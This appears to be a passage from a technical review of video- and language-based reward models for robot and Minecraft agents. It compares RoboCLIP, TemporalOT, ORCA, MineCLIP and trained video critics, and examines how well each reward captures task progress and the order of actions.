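*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested the text version of RoboCLIP on three other Meta-World tasks: opening a drawer, pushing a soccer ball into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole. RoboCLIP did poorly on all three. Unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain this, since two of the RoboCLIP researchers also worked on this paper and the code came from the original team.

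However, the study isn't a replication, because its tasks were harder. Closing a drawer takes little more than a shove, but opening one requires the robot to catch the handle, and the other two tasks require aim. Wang and colleagues also changed the camera view and the gripper's starting position, and used a different learning algorithm. Their result shows that rewards from a sentence don't extend easily to harder tasks, but it doesn't refute the original findings on easier ones.

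Their own method, RL-VLM-F, uses a large vision-language model to judge which of two images is closer to the goal, then trains a reward model on those judgments. It outperformed RoboCLIP on all three tasks even though its reward is computed from only one image. All three tasks have goals that a final image can show, so any information about movement that S3D could capture gave RoboCLIP no visible advantage. CLIP's similarity scores also did poorly on these tasks, which supports the suspicion that CLIP failed in the original ablation for reasons other than the missing frames.

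*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with RoboCLIP, also reports that text-prompted RoboCLIP does worse than a reward model trained on robot videos. Some later comparisons change the network too. For example, Luo and colleagues use the video model ViCLIP instead of S3D.

Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, because they used video demonstrations, which work best for RoboCLIP. They trained agents on ten Meta-World tasks, each with a demonstration from the same simulator, and measured the time an agent spent in a successful state as a fraction of the expert's. RoboCLIP averaged 0.05. It scored zero on nine tasks and 0.47 on closing a door, where the standard error across three training runs was 0.38.

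Differences in evaluation may explain part of the gap from the original results. Huey and colleagues tested the final policy of each run, not the one that scored best on the true reward, and they used cosine similarity instead of the dot product. Even with these differences, the nine zeros are discouraging. If RoboCLIP needs the true reward to pick out the occasional good policy, it's much less useful for tasks where no one has written such a reward.

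### Rewards that enforce the order of a demonstration

RoboCLIP compresses each video into one vector, which captures the order of events only if the model learned to encode it during training. Another approach embeds each frame separately with an ordinary image network and compares the two videos frame by frame. The method can then enforce order through explicit rules, even if the network doesn't encode time.

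A common way to compare the frames is optimal transport, which looks for the cheapest way to pair up two sets. Let c(i, j) be the distance between the agent's frame i and the demonstration's frame j, and let μ(i, j) be the weight that the cheapest pairing gives to those two frames. The reward for frame i is

rᵢ = −Σⱼ c(i, j) μ(i, j).

Every frame has the same total weight, so the agent can't do well by matching only one part of the demonstration. But the pairing ignores order. Suppose the demonstration touches a left button, then a right one, and then returns to the middle. An agent that touches the right button first produces the same three images in a different order. The best pairing still matches each image to the identical one in the demonstration, so the agent gets the same total reward as it would for following the demonstrated order.

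*Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces TemporalOT, which changes this reward in two ways. It pairs each frame only with demonstration frames from about the same time, and it measures the distance between two frames using the frames that follow them as well. Comparing short sequences captures the direction of movement, such as whether a half-closed drawer is opening or closing, even though the network processes only still images.

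With two demonstrations per task, TemporalOT averaged a 61.1% success rate across nine Meta-World tasks, compared with 35.5% for the better of two versions of plain optimal transport. But its time window relies on the agent and the demonstrator moving at a similar pace. When Fu and colleagues made the demonstration four times as fast on a task of putting a basketball through a hoop, the success rate fell from 94.4% to 43.8%.

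Huey and colleagues designed ORCA, short for ordered coverage alignment, to enforce order without requiring the same pace. It treats each frame of the demonstration as a subgoal. Let P(t, j) measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the agent's frame at time t matches subgoal j. ORCA then calculates C(t, j), which measures how well the agent has covered the first j subgoals in order by time t:

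C(t, j) = the larger of C(t − 1, j) and P(t, j) × C(t, j − 1).

The first term preserves earlier achievements, and the second gives credit for a subgoal only to the extent that the agent has already covered the ones before it. For a demonstration with N frames, the reward at time t is C(t, N − 1) P(t, N), so it is high only when the agent is in the final state after covering all the earlier ones.

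In the button example, let P be 0.9 for matching images and 0.1 for all others. An agent that touches the left button and then the right one has C = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the first two subgoals, and its final reward is 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.73. An agent that touches them in the wrong order ends in the same state, but its C stays at 0.09 and its final reward is 0.08.

The reward depends on history, so Huey and colleagues also give the policy the fraction of the episode that has passed. This input worked well enough in their experiments, though it isn't a full memory of past subgoals.

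The table shows how much enforcing order helped in three sets of experiments on Meta-World. The first two rows give success rates, and the last two give fractions of the expert's return. In the last row, most of the demonstration runs at five to ten times its original speed.

| Experiment | Plain optimal transport | TemporalOT | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 35.5% | 61.1% | – |
| Dong and colleagues | 43.5% | 50.0% | – |
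| Huey and colleagues, original speed | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Huey and colleagues, mostly sped up | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

The second row comes from *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025), which compared simulator states instead of images. The paper also tried rewarding each state for its closeness to the nearest state anywhere in the demonstration. Agents trained on that reward never succeeded at any of the nine tasks, partly because an agent can earn a high reward by staying near the starting position, which is part of the demonstration.

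In Dong and colleagues' experiments, optimal transport ignored order and still reached 87% of TemporalOT's average success rate. This doesn't quite support their conclusion that agents learn little or nothing online without temporal constraints. Like TemporalOT, optimal transport requires the agent to match the whole demonstration. On many of these tasks, covering all the stages seems to matter more than an explicit rule about their order, perhaps because physics already imposes the order, as when a robot has to pick up a ball before it can carry it to the hoop.

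ORCA doesn't strictly enforce order in practice either. In one task, the robot must pick up a stick and push a bottle with it. When Huey and colleagues trained agents on ORCA's reward from the start, the robot pushed the bottle without the stick. Its arm started close enough to the stick to get partial credit for the early subgoals, and the reward for the later subgoals made up for the missing credit. Training with TemporalOT first and then switching to ORCA solved this problem.

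The two methods also treat speed differently. If the demonstrator closes a drawer slowly, TemporalOT favors an agent that moves at the same pace. ORCA gives its highest rewards once the agent has covered all the subgoals, so an agent that finishes them quickly has more time to collect those rewards. Slamming the drawer could therefore earn more than pushing it gently through the same positions. ORCA is the better choice if the demonstrator's pace is irrelevant, but a poor one if the agent needs to move slowly.

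Both methods also have trouble with small objects. In one task, the robot has to put a brown block into a hole in the table. Some of Fu and colleagues' agents moved the arm to the hole much as the demonstrator did, but without the block. The block is close in color to the table, so the image network may barely detect it. Huey and colleagues saw a similar problem in ORCA's failures, where the arm followed the general motion but the gripper didn't line up with the object. RoboCLIP's twirling policy missed the handle but still opened the cabinet.

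## Training Minecraft agents from captions

No RoboCLIP experiment changes only how the model combines frames. Experiments with MineCLIP, a reward model for the video game Minecraft, come closer. *MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares agents trained on scores from two versions of MineCLIP, which learned from the same videos. One version averages the frames' embeddings, and the other combines them with attention. Agents trained with the attention version did far better at milking and hunting animals, no better overall at fighting monsters, and worse at finding an ocean or a portal.

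### From narrated videos to a reward

Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos from YouTube, totaling 33 years of footage. They searched the transcripts for the names of creatures, blocks and items, and took 640,000 clips of up to 16 seconds, each captioned with the words spoken at about the same time. Every caption therefore includes at least one of these names but may not describe an action.

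MineCLIP starts from CLIP and learns from these pairs by contrastive training, which changes only the last two layers of CLIP's image and text networks. It embeds 16 frames separately, and a temporal aggregator combines the embeddings into one. The averaging version takes their mean, so the order of the frames doesn't affect the score. The attention version uses two transformer layers instead.

While an agent plays, MineCLIP scores its latest 16 frames at every step. It compares them with the task's prompt and with several other prompts, then converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. If sᵢ is the similarity to prompt i, G is the task's prompt and τ is a temperature, the probability of the task's prompt is

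P = exp(s_G/τ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ).

With N prompts in total, guessing would give 1/N. The main version of the reward pays only for doing better than that:

r = max(P − 1/N, 0).

For "shear a sheep", the other prompts might be "hunt a sheep", "milk a cow" and "hunt a cow". Suppose, for illustration, that the agent is only looking at a sheep, and MineCLIP gives each sheep prompt a probability of 0.4 and each cow prompt 0.1. The agent earns 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 per step without shearing anything. If it shears the sheep and MineCLIP gives the shearing prompt 0.9, the reward is 0.65. The reward also depends on the choice of other prompts. *RL-GPT* (2024) uses 31 other prompts, which lowers the subtracted guessing rate to 1/32. If the extra prompts received almost no probability, looking at the sheep would earn 0.37.

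Only "hunt a sheep" requires the model to identify more than the animal, and even this task may not require it to recognize an action. The agent starts the shearing task with shears and the hunting task with a sword. If the tool is visible in its hand, the model could favor the right prompt from a single frame, before the agent acts.

Fan and colleagues found that rewarding the raw probability could teach agents to stare at a static object, such as a portal, without approaching it. They therefore rewarded the change in probability, P_t − P_{t−1}, for the tasks in their "Creative" group. Without discounting, the intermediate values cancel, as they do with progress rewards, so the total reward depends only on the first and last windows.

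### Attention and averaging, task by task

The table shows the percentage of episodes that succeeded, averaged over three training runs with 200 test episodes each. The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs. The hand-written rewards use information from the simulator, such as the distance to an animal and whether a blow landed. "Success only" is a sparse reward, and "CLIP" is the original image model without Minecraft training.

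| Task | What it needs | Attention | Averaging | Hand-written | Success only | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | action on an animal | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 6.5 ± 3.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | action on an animal | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 48.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | action on an animal | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 52.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | action on an animal | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 41.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
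| Fight a spider | combat | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 60.1 ± 42.5 | 87.5 | 47.8 | 0.0 |
| Fight a zombie | combat | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 72.3 ± 6.4 | 49.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Fight a zombie pigman | combat | 1.6 ± 2.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fight an enderman | combat | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Find a Nether portal | object in view | 37.4 ± 40.8 | 89.8 ± 5.7 | – | – | 26.3 |
| Find an ocean | object in view | 33.4 ± 45.6 | 54.3 ± 40.7 | – | – | 9.9 |
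| Dig a hole | action with a visible result | 91.6 ± 5.9 | 88.1 ± 13.3 | – | – | 0.0 |
| Lay carpet | action with a visible result | 97.6 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 1.0 | – | – | 0.0 |

On the four animal tasks, the mean success rate is 42% with attention and 2% with plain averaging. On the two tasks that need only an object in view, it is 35% with attention and 72% with plain averaging. This is roughly what we would expect if attention captured actions and added little when a still image is enough. The other six tasks fit this explanation less well. Combat also involves action, yet the mean is 32% with attention and 33% with plain averaging. The two versions are almost equal on digging and carpet-laying too, but a hole or a carpet is visible in a single frame, so the averaging version may have rewarded the result rather than the action.

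Compared with agents trained on hand-written rewards, agents trained with the attention version did about as well at milking, better at hunting cows, and much worse on both sheep tasks. Fan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference across the eight tasks that had both kinds of reward. This is weak evidence that the rewards are equally good, because there were few tasks and the results varied widely.

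Agents trained with the original CLIP as the reward never succeeded on those eight tasks, and did worse against spiders than agents trained with the sparse reward. Fan and colleagues suspect that CLIP's reward is misleading because Minecraft's animals look too unlike real ones. CLIP is therefore a poor baseline for measuring how much frame order helps. The averaging version is a better baseline because it can recognize a Minecraft cow but ignores frame order.

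The last four tasks have no programmed test of success, so Fan and colleagues used the attention version of MineCLIP to classify episodes as successes or failures. This should favor agents trained on that version's score, which makes the averaging version's lead on portals more striking. To check the classifications, they had people label 100 successful and 100 failed episodes per task. Both versions of MineCLIP closely matched the labels, with F1 scores (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of at least 97%. This doesn't rule out errors on the behavior of agents trained to get high scores from MineCLIP.

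### Whether order made the difference

The four animal results are weaker evidence for temporal modelling than they appear, because Fan and colleagues trained one agent on all four tasks together. The comparison therefore rests on three training runs for each version. Over all twelve tasks, the attention version leads by an average of 7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10 (author's calculation).

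Attention may also help without using the order of the frames. It can give more weight to the frames that show the cow most clearly, or detect combinations of features that averaging would lose. The two extra layers also give the model more capacity to adapt to Minecraft.

The formula for the reward mattered as much as the aggregator. With the attention version and the main formula, agents hunted cows successfully in 83.5% of episodes. The rate was 0% when Fan and colleagues rewarded the raw probability, without subtracting 1/N or cutting off at zero, and also when they rewarded the change in probability. In all three cases the same model scored the same kind of clips. An agent can therefore fail to learn an action even when the reward contains useful information about it, so the averaging version's failures don't prove that its scores lack that information.

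The training procedure also had large effects. Fan and colleagues trained another agent on all twelve tasks by having it imitate successful episodes from earlier training. It succeeded at shearing sheep 73.5% of the time, up from 12.1%, and at finding portals 99.1% of the time, up from 37.4%. The attention version's poor result on portals is therefore better explained by agents learning unreliably from its reward than by portals being hard to learn to find.

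As with RoboCLIP, shuffling the frames before scoring would be a more direct test. If agents still learned to milk cows, the order of frames within the window would not explain the advantage. The MineDojo code page has trained weights for both versions, so this test wouldn't require retraining MineCLIP.

Even a clear result would show only whether agents complete tasks. None of the twelve prompts specifies how to do the task, such as by approaching the cow slowly, and collecting a bucket of milk counts as success however the agent does it.

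### Recognising the animal or the action

*CLIP4MC* (Ding, Luo and colleagues) argues that MineCLIP mostly captures which entities are present. The paper reports that MineCLIP gave similarly high rewards whenever the target was in view, and sometimes higher rewards when the agent was farther away, which could encourage the agent to keep its distance.

Other researchers saw the same problem. Jiang and Lu (2024), in *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, show an episode in which the agent walks up to a cow while MineCLIP's reward rises and falls regardless of the distance. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction*, trained agents with MineCLIP's reward to collect logs and to hunt cows and sheep. Success rates were 0% to 1%, which they attribute to a reward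 that doesn't rise consistently as the agent approaches its target. *Auto MC-Reward* (2023), however, reports that the MineCLIP reward performed strongly on a task of approaching a target but was too slow to compute at every step.

The first remedy that Ding and colleagues tried was a motion encoder. It takes pairs of frames at several different intervals, extracts features from each pair, and combines them into a motion embedding m. If v is MineCLIP's usual video embedding and w is the text embedding, the new score is

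½ cos(v, w) + ½ cos(m, w).

They trained this model and a version without the motion encoder on the same cleaned set of YouTube clips. Agents trained with the motion encoder succeeded more often on all six tasks tested. This second comparison with fixed training data favors temporal modelling more consistently than the first. But two of the tasks only required agents to find and approach a cow or a sheep. A target that looks larger from one frame to the next is a useful sign of approach, so the encoder may have helped agents get closer without recognising milking or shearing. The encoder also made the network larger, and the researchers chose each model's checkpoint by how well agents learned from it.

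The motion encoder didn't improve video search. The model ranked the right match first 11.9% of the time with the encoder and 12.2% without it. So a search benchmark can miss a difference that matters for training agents.

A team with some of the same members later dropped the motion encoder. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (Jiang, Yue and colleagues, 2023) keeps MineCLIP's architecture but changes its training so that the score reflects how large the target looks. When the target is small, the team replaces the matching clip with a mismatched one with a probability of at most 0.5, so the model learns to be less confident about distant targets. Giving clips with small targets less weight in training had not worked, because the model still learned to separate matches from mismatches.

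Jiang and colleagues tested the resulting reward on eight harvesting, hunting and combat tasks, and report better performance than with MineCLIP's reward. The change makes the score a better measure of the agent's progress towards the animal, but not of what the agent does once it gets there, because apparent size is a property of a single image. Jiang and colleagues also expect no benefit on tasks like digging a hole, where there is no target to measure until the agent has finished.

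Jiang and Lu go further and compute a reward from the current frame alone. They adapt MineCLIP to estimate where the target is in the image, then reward the agent for making the target large and central. Agents learned several skills with this single-frame reward that they failed to learn with MineCLIP's 16-frame score. As in the robot tasks where RL-VLM-F beat RoboCLIP, interpreting one image better helped more than using several images.

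### Smoothing a noisy score

DECKARD, an agent that learns to craft Minecraft items from a language model's plans, uses MineCLIP more cautiously. Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, average the score over 50 steps to get a value m, then calculate

r = 0.005 × max(0, m − 21).

The agent receives the MineCLIP reward only when the score reaches a new maximum for the episode. It also gets a reward of 1 for obtaining the item. If m reaches 25, the MineCLIP reward is 0.02, one fiftieth of the reward for the item.

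These precautions make sense if the raw score is noisy. The offset removes the reward for weak matches, the averaging reduces jumps from step to step, and the small scale keeps the score from outweighing success. Rewarding only a new maximum also removes the incentive to stare, because an agent that stays put soon stops receiving reward. Fan and colleagues' hand-written reward functions apply a similar rule to distance, rewarding the agent only when it gets closer to the animal than before.

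The processing makes the reward less suited to judging how the agent acts. Averaging over 50 steps blurs a brief action and discards the order of the scores. Once the agent has reached its maximum score, acting clumsily doesn't reduce the MineCLIP reward it has already earned.

### What a sliding window rewards

MineCLIP's window moves forward as the agent acts, so the reward depends only on recent motion. *VLM-AR3L* (2026), which still uses the attention version as a baseline, gives no reward until the first 16 frames are available and then scores only the latest 16. If the task is to milk a cow and then shear a sheep, and getting from one animal to the other takes more than 16 frames, no window contains both actions, and adding up the rewards doesn't recover their order. Fan and colleagues suggest giving MineCLIP the steps of a longer task one at a time, so a separate program would track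 the order, much as a reward machine does.

The window is also very short. Minecraft updates 20 times per second, so if the agent acts at every update, 16 frames cover 0.8 seconds. MineCLIP was trained on 16 frames spread over 8 to 16 seconds. Movements in the agent's clips would then look 10 to 20 times slower than in the training clips (author's calculation), and a window may contain little change for attention to use.

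Camera movement is an exception, because an agent can turn sharply from one step to the next. During training, these turns made the agents' videos so unlike human play that MineCLIP's rewards became much less reliable. Fan and colleagues therefore added a separate penalty for abrupt changes in the policy's action probabilities. The smoother movement came partly from this penalty, so it isn't evidence that MineCLIP's rewards taught agents to move like people.

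## Critics trained on robot videos

S3D and MineCLIP learned from narrated videos, and narrators seldom mention whether an attempt succeeded. A trained critic is a video-language model that researchers fine-tune on robot videos to output rewards. These videos show completed tasks, and some collections include failed attempts, so the critic's score should measure success better than scores from S3D or MineCLIP. Whether the score also reflects how the robot performs the task depends on which differences between videos affect the training loss.

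*Video-Language Critic* (Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes a critic of the same name, abbreviated VLC. The journal version is Alakuijala et al. (2025).

### Scoring the caption and the frames together

VLC starts from CLIP. It takes 12 evenly spaced frames from a video and embeds each one separately, as CLIP4Clip does. It then feeds the frame embeddings and the caption embedding into a single transformer that outputs the score, rather than comparing a finished video embedding with the caption's. The caption can therefore affect which information the transformer uses from the frames.

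Alakuijala and colleagues use positional encodings because a reversed video should usually get a very different reward. CLIP's text encoder also takes word order into account, unlike S3D's.

The training loss has two terms. The first is contrastive. If S(v, c) is the score of video v with caption c, and a batch has N matching pairs, the loss for finding the right caption for each video is

−(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp S(vᵢ, cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp S(vᵢ, cⱼ) ].

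VLC averages this with the corresponding loss for finding the right video for each caption.

The second term is a ranking loss, which penalises any fall in the score during a successful video. With v[1:t] for the first t frames of a video, it is

(α/N) Σᵢ Σₜ max(0, S(vᵢ[1:t], cᵢ) − S(vᵢ[1:t+1], cᵢ)),

where α sets its weight against the contrastive term. The table works this out for a four-frame video of a drawer closing, with invented scores.

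| Score after frames 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Falls | Penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | none | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | none | 0 |

For the second video, training would lower the score after frame 2 and raise the score after frame 3 until the dip disappeared. The last row has no penalty even though the score stays at 0 until the drawer is shut. The ranking loss penalizes drops in the score but doesn't require a steady rise, so a score that responds only to the end state can satisfy it.

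Alakuijala and colleagues chose this design using recordings from VLMbench, a simulator in which a robot arm picks up objects that fit a description, such as "the larger object". They tested each version on 19 scenes. Each scene had several videos that began from the same position but showed the arm grasping different objects, and the model passed if it scored the correct video higher than all the others. Without the ranking term, VLC passed 80.0% of the scenes, compared with 60.0% for a version that embeds captions and videos separately. Adding the ranking term at a weight of 33 raised VLC's pass rate to 88.4%. Weights of 3.3, 10 and 100 gave 82.1%, 83.2% and 85.3%.

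The improvement from 80.0% to 88.4% is only 1.6 scenes out of 19, and each figure has an uncertainty of about 5 percentage points. The researchers also picked the weight of 33 because it did best on these scenes. The test measures whether the model can tell which object the arm grasped. The last frame usually shows that, so the result is weak evidence that the ranking term helps the model interpret movement.

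### Learning unseen tasks

The main experiments use Meta-World. To test VLC on unseen tasks, Alakuijala and colleagues first trained it on about 1,600 successful videos and 1,300 failures from 40 tasks. They made the failures by replacing most of the demonstrator's actions with random ones. They then used VLC to train agents on six other tasks, where the agents also received the simulator's success reward. The researchers recorded each agent's success rate at the point in training where an agent with a hand-designed reward would have solved the task, so the figures measure how fast agents learn rather than how well they eventually do.

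Other reward models trained on the same tasks for comparison included LOReL, which Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*. LOReL is a classifier that takes the first and current images of an episode and estimates whether the change between them fulfils the instruction.

| Reward, in addition to success | Frames scored | 2 easier tasks | 4 harder tasks | All 6 |
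|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLC | 12 | 58 ± 22% | 79 ± 8% | 72 ± 11% |
| LOReL | 2 | 57 ± 21% | 60 ± 6% | 59 ± 9% |
| RoboCLIP, fine-tuned | 32 | 46 ± 26% | 51 ± 11% | 50 ± 12% |
| None | – | 39 ± 12% | 42 ± 10% | 41 ± 8% |

VLC improved on the success reward alone by 31 percentage points. LOReL, which sees only the first and current frames, improved on it by 18 points. Much of this benchmark can therefore be scored from those two frames. That makes sense for tasks like opening a door or pressing a handle, where success means moving an object to the right place.

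The remaining 13 points between LOReL and VLC are about the size of the uncertainty. They also needn't come from the extra frames, because the two models have different training losses. A version of VLC that sees only the first and last frames would settle this, but Alakuijala and colleagues don't report one. LIV, a model that scores single images, reached 63% on the four harder tasks, slightly more than LOReL. (The paper gives LIV an overall average of 39%, which doesn't match its own breakdown by difficulty. The breakdown averages 52%.)

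In a separate test without reinforcement learning, the researchers took one correct movement and five incorrect ones for each unseen task and checked whether the correct one scored highest. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. VLC averaged 80%, RoboCLIP 46% and LOReL 36%. VLC's accuracy ranged from 20% to 100%, and RoboCLIP beat it in two of the twelve cases.

The incorrect movements aimed at random positions, so many of them should be recognisable from where the gripper or object ends up. Missing frames alone are therefore unlikely to explain LOReL's poor result here. The result also suggests that the simulator's success reward contributed a good deal to LOReL's 59%.

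VLC can also learn from videos of other robots. Alakuijala and colleagues trained a version on 698,000 captioned recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a collection from many robotics laboratories. Only 0.33% of these show the type of robot that Meta-World simulates. On 25 Meta-World tasks, agents trained with this version reached 63%, compared with 58% for the success reward alone and 78% for a version of VLC trained on videos of all 50 Meta-World tasks. The average gain of 5 points is small, but agents learned about twice as fast with the critic on tasks they solved both with and without it. A critic trained without videos from the simulator can apparently recognise some kinds of progress there.

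### Learning what to do, and leaving how to the policy

Alakuijala and colleagues wanted the critic to learn what to accomplish, because videos of many different robots can teach that. They left how to accomplish it to the policy, because that depends on the robot. They count it as an advantage that a policy can finish faster than the demonstrator or find a better solution, so a critic that rewarded only the demonstrated movement would suit their purpose less well.

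So VLC uses time to measure progress. If it works as intended, a gentle push and a slam get the same score when the drawer is equally far shut. But the slam can still get a higher total reward, because the reward at every step is the current score minus the score at the first step. Suppose the score is the fraction of the way shut. Over four steps, a gentle push that scores 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 gets a total of 2, while a slam that scores 0, 1, 1 and 1 gets 3. VLC would remove this advantage if it rewarded only the change in score from one step to the next.

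The success reward adds to the pressure for speed because it has a weight of 50, while the critic's score has a weight of 1. Alakuijala and colleagues chose these weights so that success, once achieved, overrides the critic. With the discount factor of 0.99 from the earlier drawer example, finishing in 15 steps instead of 17 raises the value of a reward of 50 by about 0.86. Even if the critic scored gentle movements higher, the agent would slow down only if the higher scores were worth more than that.

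Nair and colleagues pointed out that LOReL can't handle instructions such as "close the drawer slowly", which depend on the path, and suggested training on whole video clips instead. VLC trains on whole clips, and its designers expect that it could handle tasks that depend on history, such as circular or repetitive movements, but their experiments don't test this. None of its losses compares two videos that reach the same result in different ways.

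### When later means better

The ranking loss uses only successful videos, in which a robot usually gets closer to its goal as time passes. A model can therefore avoid the penalty either by tracking progress on the task or by counting frames.

The second video in the table above, for example, had scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, with a dip at the third frame. If the model adds 0.2 for every frame it has seen, the scores become 0.3, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.7. The penalty is now 0, although the model has learned nothing about drawers. The contrastive term doesn't discourage this either. If all complete videos have four frames, each complete video's score rises by 0.8, and the factor exp(0.8) cancels from the numerator and denominator.

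A bonus for elapsed time does little harm in episodes of equal length, since every policy receives the same amount, but it makes the score a poor guide to whether the robot has just gained or lost progress. The ranking loss can also mislead the critic, because robots sometimes succeed after a setback, such as a slipped grip. *UR-VC* (2026), a method for correcting time-based progress labels, estimates that the task was going backwards in 13.4% of the frames in its cloth-handling recordings. Penalising every fall in the score would train a critic to ignore these setbacks.

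Two later comparisons suggest this is a practical problem. Zhang and colleagues trained VLC on five demonstrations for each of 20 Meta-World tasks. On successful videos of unseen tasks, its score rose fairly consistently with time (correlation 0.64). But when it ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts by agents, the rank correlation with the correct order was −0.18, slightly worse than chance. A score that rises with time could produce this reversal if the failed attempts ran longer, though Zhang and colleagues don't test that explanation.

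In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) recorded a robot folding T-shirts and selected 12 successful attempts, 12 partly successful ones and 12 failures. Their version of VLC classified all 36 as successes, and it did the same with 36 attempts at unloading dishes.

Neither team appears to have trained VLC on failed attempts, whereas Alakuijala and colleagues include them when available. The comparisons are therefore better evidence against learning from successes alone than against VLC used as intended.

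### Learning from failed attempts

VLC's failure videos have no captions, so the ranking loss doesn't use them. They are extra wrong answers when the model is trained to pick the video that matches a caption. Because they show the same robot, table and objects as the successes, recognising the scene isn't enough to reject them. The contrastive term scores each video as a whole, so the model can learn from it that an attempt failed, but not when it went wrong. If the failed videos have the same number of frames as the successful ones, a bonus for elapsed time raises both scores equally and still cancels.

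In *Adapt2Reward*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) try to distinguish kinds of failure. They point out that a model trained on human videos may distinguish closing a drawer from opening one but miss an incomplete closing or an accidental reopening. People rarely post videos of such failures. A plain success-or-failure classifier trained on a few robot videos may give high scores only to successes that resemble those in its training videos.

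Adapt2Reward sorts each task's failure videos into three clusters with similar embeddings and repeats the sorting after every pass through the data. Each cluster gets a failure prompt, a short sequence of learned vectors that the model puts in front of the task's description. Nobody has to describe the failure in words. Let v be a video's embedding, t the embedding of its task description, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ the embeddings of the same description with each failure prompt. For a successful video, training raises

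exp(v · t/τ) / [ Σⱼ exp(v · tⱼ/τ) + Σₖ exp(v · fₖ/τ) ],

where the first sum covers the descriptions in the batch and τ is a temperature. This moves the video towards its own description and away from the three kinds of failure. For a failed video in cluster m, training raises

exp(v · fₘ/τ) / [ exp(v · t/τ) + Σₖ exp(v · fₖ/τ) ].

Yang and colleagues tested the critic by having a planner choose the actions whose predicted video scored highest. They trained the critic on robot videos of three tasks and tested it on four others. With robot videos alone, the planner succeeded 29.9% of the time. Adding human videos of six tasks raised the success rate to 69.3%. LIV with the same successful videos reached 38.8%.

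Human videos contributed much of the improvement. In separate ablations, the critic generalised less well without the failures, and failure prompts worked better than a plain classifier. Combining failures from random exploration and from near-successes also worked better than using either alone.

Failure prompts could in principle teach manner if someone labelled slams as failed attempts at "gently close the drawer", since the model could then learn a prompt for them. But Yang and colleagues label an attempt as a failure when the robot doesn't complete the task, and a drawer that was incompletely closed or reopened is visibly open at the end. One of their training tasks, poking a cup so lightly that it barely moves, does sound like a matter of manner, but comparing the first and last frames shows whether the cup moved. The task also wasn't among the four they used to test generalisation.

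### Rewinding successful videos

Collecting failures takes extra work, so some researchers make them by reversing successes. LOReL's training data includes reversed pairs of images, labelled as failures. In Nair and colleagues' tests on a real robot, with ten attempts at each of five tasks, the average success rate was 66% with these pairs and 36% without them. All of the difference came from opening two drawers and moving a stapler, while the success rates for reaching towards an object didn't change. *TimeRewarder* (2025), which estimates the progress between two frames, also uses reversed pairs. Without them, it overrates failures as partial successes.

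Zhang and colleagues' method, ReWiND, trains a critic to estimate progress from the frames so far. For frame t of a successful video with T frames, the target is t/T. If the video is paired with the wrong instruction, the target is always 0. ReWiND also plays some videos forward to a random frame and then backward for a random number of frames, so a clip of a robot grasping a cup looks as if the robot then lost its grip.

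For a ten-frame video that plays to frame 6 and then rewinds by three frames, the model sees

frames 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 3,

and the correct answers are

0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3.

A model that only counts frames would output 0.9 at the end and have a large loss. ReWiND also makes counting harder by giving a position code only to the first frame. When Zhang and colleagues gave every frame a position code, the score followed successful videos of unseen tasks more closely, and the rank correlation rose from 0.79 to 0.85. But the correlation for ranking agents' attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Removing the rewound clips had a larger effect, lowering the correlation for agents' attempts to 0.56.

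SARM also uses rewinding, and Chen and colleagues found a similar effect. They measured how well SARM classified the 36 folding attempts by subtracting the share it got wrong from the share it got right. Without rewinding, this score fell from 0.94 to 0.67, but the error on human demonstrations hardly changed, so testing on successful demonstrations alone can't reveal the problem.

Rewinding corrects the assumption that later is better, but it doesn't teach the model to distinguish ways of acting. In the example, the correct answer for frame 4 is 0.4 whether the video plays forwards or backwards. A model that estimated progress perfectly from each image alone would have no loss on either the forward or the rewound part. Zhang and colleagues interpret the benefit of rewinding as a sign that the model captures more temporal information. It could equally mean that the model relies less on elapsed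 time and more on what the current frame shows.

Reversed videos are also imperfect imitations of failure. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that a real setback, such as a dropped object, runs forwards in time. A dropped cup falls away from the gripper, but in a rewound clip of a lift, the gripper carries the cup down. A rewound clip of a robot pushing a drawer shut is even stranger, because the drawer slides open by itself as the hand retreats.

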